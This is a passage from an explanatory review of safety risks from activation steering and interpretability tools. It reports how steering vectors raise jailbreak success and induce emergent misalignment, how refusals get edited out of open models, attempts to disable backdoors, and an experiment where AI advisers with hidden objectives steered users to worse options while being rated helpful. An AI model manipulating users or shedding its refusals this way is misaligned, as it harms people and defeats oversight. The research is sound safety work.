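| | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| No steering | 24.5% / 43.5% | 9.0% / 20.6% | 1.5% / 4.7% |
| Original vector | 35.0% / 63.5% | 26.8% / 59.5% | 12.5% / 51.2% |
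| Known refusal direction removed | 33.6% / 61.4% | 18.8% / 35.9% | 10.8% / 51.4% |
| Learned direction removed | 15.7% / 29.5% | 7.5% / 20.3% | 2.3% / 8.3% |

The learned correction removed most or all of the added risk, including from three kinds of attack that the search had not used. On average, the corrected vectors had 105% of the original effect on the trait in Qwen-7B, 113% in Llama and 88% in Qwen-14B. Refusals of ordinary harmless requests hardly changed, but refusals of harmless requests that sound dangerous rose by up to about 4 percentage points compared with the original vectors.

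This is good evidence that developers can avoid much of the safety cost, at least for these traits, which Li and Kasneci chose because they respond well to steering. It is weaker evidence that the corrected vector has no effect on safety. On Qwen-7B, both adding and subtracting the vector lowered attack success below the unsteered level for most attacks. If the correction had only removed a harmful component, the rate should have returned to that level. The search also rewarded extra refusals, and it needed both of its limits because without them the steered Llama model refused about 50 percentage points more of the harmless requests.

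### Vectors from a badly trained model

A steering vector can also carry over problems from the data used to produce it. Models fine-tuned to write insecure code can start to misbehave on unrelated tasks, which researchers call emergent misalignment. Cao, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment*, tested whether steering could have the same effect. They fine-tuned six models on insecure code, derived steering vectors from the fine-tuned models and added them to the original models.

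The table gives the share of harmful requests that each model answered in a harmful and coherent way, on two standard tests:

| Model | StrongREJECT: original / fine-tuned / steered | HEx-PHI: original / fine-tuned / steered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0% / 11.5% / 18.2% | 0.3% / 21.7% / 27.0% |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 0.3% / 13.4% / 19.8% | 0% / 26.3% / 39.7% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0% / 19.8% / 23.3% | 0% / 28.7% / 35.3% |
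| Qwen2.5-32B | 1.6% / 21.7% / 57.5% | 4.3% / 32.7% / 62.0% |
| Gemma3-12B | 2.9% / 1.9% / 11.2% | 2.7% / 6.7% / 15.3% |
| Llama3.1-8B | 2.2% / 0.6% / 20.5% | 4.3% / 8.0% / 34.0% |

Steering did more damage than fine-tuning in all 12 comparisons. The steered models' harmful answers also contained less irrelevant code, which would make them easier to use. Vectors from models fine-tuned on secure code did not cause comparable damage, which suggests the flaws in the training data were responsible.

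On Qwen3.5-27B, steering caused harmful answers in all 16 categories of request, but it did so more often than fine-tuning did in only eight. The rate of harmful answers also depended heavily on the strength of the edit, ranging from 0% to 37% in a separate test on the same model. At the highest strength, the rate fell to zero only because the answers had become incoherent.

Both tests consist of harmful requests, so they mainly measure whether a model stops refusing. Emergent misalignment first drew attention because models gave disturbing answers to innocent questions, and these figures don't show how often steering causes that. Still, a developer could cause misalignment by accident, for instance by deriving a "coding" vector from a model trained on flawed code.

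### A steered model needs its own safety tests

The steered models in these experiments had the same weights as the originals. A developer who tested only the original model would have missed the problem, and so would a customer who added a vector to an open model and relied on its published safety report. Xiong and colleagues recommend testing the model with and without steering, and repeating the tests whenever the vector, its strength or the steered layers change.

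Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single vector that steered a model towards a different task at each of four strengths. In another experiment, two vectors each worked for their own task, but their sum steered the model towards an unrelated one. Hewitt searched for these vectors deliberately, so the results don't show how often ordinary vectors behave this way. They are still a reason to test the exact combination of vectors and strengths that will be used, because a safe result at one strength, or for two vectors separately, doesn't guarantee that other combinations are safe.

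In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues warn that multiple-choice tests can miss damage to a model's written answers. Asking the steered model about itself is also unreliable. *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking* (Kocielnik, Song and colleagues, 2026) found that largely separate directions control what a model reports about its appetite for risk and how much risk it takes. A vector could therefore make a model take more risks without changing its answers to a questionnaire about risk.

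Fine-tuning also requires new safety tests, since Guan and colleagues found that even harmless training data can undo a model's refusals. The need for tests is easier to overlook with a steering vector, because a developer can add one in minutes and may think of it as a setting.

### Deliberate misuse

People who have a model's weights can edit the model so that it stops refusing requests. Harabor and colleagues report that over 9,000 models on Hugging Face have names indicating such a change.

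Tools for reading activations also raise a privacy concern. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that NLAs, which describe activations in words, reveal traits of a user that the model can infer from the conversation, such as gender or occupation. In the Russian case, the descriptions mentioned what the model took to be the user's native language. NLAs often get details wrong, so a company that used them to profile users would also attribute false traits to people.

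Companies could use activations to profile users, though this is not a documented practice. A company that already has a conversation doesn't need an NLA to profile the person who wrote it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model with the full text would probably do well on all their tests of what NLAs reveal. The risk would be greater if a company deleted conversations but kept the activations, because an NLA can work from the activations alone. Probes could also let a company score every conversation for signs of an illness or a political leaning at almost no cost.

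At least one company has planned to steer a model without telling the users affected. In June 2026, Anthropic announced safeguards that would make Claude Fable 5 less effective at helping people develop leading AI models. In the system card, as quoted by Willison (2026), Anthropic wrote that the safeguards "will not be visible to the user" and listed steering vectors as one of three possible methods, along with changing the prompt and a limited form of fine-tuning. Anthropic expected the safeguards to affect about 0.03% of traffic.

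Researchers objected strongly to the policy. The News International's *Anthropic explains why Claude Fable 5's safety guardrails were invisible* (2026) reports that critics called it "secret sabotage" and that Anthropic apologised. According to thezvi's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the company reversed the policy within 48 hours, and users can now see when a flagged request goes to an older model instead. The plan was to limit help with one kind of work and did not involve changing the model's opinions or personality. The announcement doesn't show how much the plan would have relied on steering vectors.

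Whoever runs a model could use the same methods to change its persona or political views, since researchers have found directions for both. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment, published in September 2026, that suggests users might not notice. Researchers gave AI advisers a hidden objective to promote a worse option, such as an unsuitable fitness tracker, and 233 participants rated their options before and after taking advice. The misaligned advisers raised the odds of preferring a worse option by roughly five to eight times, yet 79–87% of participants called them helpful when the decision was financial.

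This experiment supports the worry about covert influence, but that worry is not specific to activations. An operator could also give a model a hidden objective through its prompt or fine-tuning, and users would still see only the advice. Steering would make detection harder, though, because it leaves no instruction in the prompt for a user to extract and no change in the weights for an auditor to find.

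### How much risk the tools add

Users of closed models cannot edit activations, because the company keeps the weights and sends back only text. Unless somebody steals the weights, this is a strong reply to the fear that customers will edit out a model's refusals. It doesn't answer the concern about accidents. The attackers in Xiong and colleagues' study could only send prompts and read the answers, but the vectors the developer had added still helped them. It also doesn't address covert influence by the company, which has full access to its own model.

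Anyone who has an open model's weights can already fine-tune it. Xiong and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Qi and colleagues, which found that fine-tuning on a small number of harmful examples can undo a model's safety training. People could therefore remove refusals even if nobody had studied activations, so editing activations adds only the risk that goes beyond what fine-tuning already poses.

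A simple edit that removes a model's refusals can take less computation and skill than fine-tuning, so modified versions may appear sooner after a model's release and in greater numbers. But once one person has done the work by either method, others can download the result, so most people who want a model without refusals don't need to modify one themselves. Some of the models that Harabor and colleagues describe have had millions of downloads.

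Steering may also give an attacker better results than fine-tuning. Cao and colleagues' steered models gave more harmful answers than the fine-tuned ones, with less stray code. However, the researchers had to fine-tune a model to derive the steering vector, so their method saves no work. An attacker could also fine-tune directly on harmful answers instead of insecure code, which might remove the advantage.

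Publication helps defenders as well as attackers. Li and Kasneci released the code for their correction, which developers can apply to vectors they already use. *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (2026) reports that training a model to begin its refusals in varied ways can weaken attacks that remove refusals by editing. Xiong and colleagues argue that developers may be unknowingly weakening their models, so keeping the problem secret would leave those models exposed.

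Defenders of open models benefit less, because a developer cannot recall weights already downloaded. A model that resists editing may still be vulnerable to fine-tuning. Editing also doesn't always work as a defence. Someone who removes a model's refusals could also hide a backdoor in it, so Harabor and colleagues tried to switch off backdoors in 16 models by steering. A steering direction built from general questions worked no better than random directions. They got better results with a direction built from the backdoor's trigger, but a real user wouldn't know the trigger.

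If these replies are right, the tools probably add little to the danger that people will strip refusals from open models. Even a small added danger matters more when the model has dangerous knowledge, so removing that knowledge before release would protect against both editing and fine-tuning. For closed models, most of the added risk comes from what companies do themselves, and safety tests and disclosure can reduce it. For example, outsiders could object to the hidden safeguards in Claude Fable 5 only because Anthropic had described them in the system card.

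### Do the tools also speed up AI progress?

A method that shows why a model fails can help developers fix the failure, which may make the model more capable or more profitable. If many such improvements speed up competition between companies, interpretability research could leave less time for safety work, even though each project makes a particular model safer.

Several results support the first step of this argument. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used NLAs to trace two odd behaviours, including the switch to Russian, to faults in the training data. Repairing such faults improves a model for everybody. Xiong and colleagues' JSON vector raised the share of valid output by 6 to 13 percentage points on three models, which would be useful in a commercial product. Goodfire's use of probes as rewards may be the clearest example, because it greatly reduced the computation needed to produce rewards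 for reinforcement learning. The company used the method to reduce hallucinations, but developers could try it with any property that a probe can measure.

The gains are small or narrow so far. Goodfire's training reduced hallucinations but did not raise the model's general ability. Developers can enforce valid JSON by restricting which tokens a model may choose, without reading or editing its activations. In the comparisons described earlier, prompting usually steered models better than editing did, and preference training did better than editing when researchers had plenty of data. Other methods therefore often work better for a company that mainly wants a more capable model.

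None of these experiments tests whether a better product leads to faster competition and less time for safety. To estimate that effect, someone would have to compare how quickly companies improve their models with and without the tools. Amodei's view that faster interpretability research has few meaningful downsides is consistent with the small gains measured so far, but it could be harder to defend if training on probe scores produces large gains in general ability.
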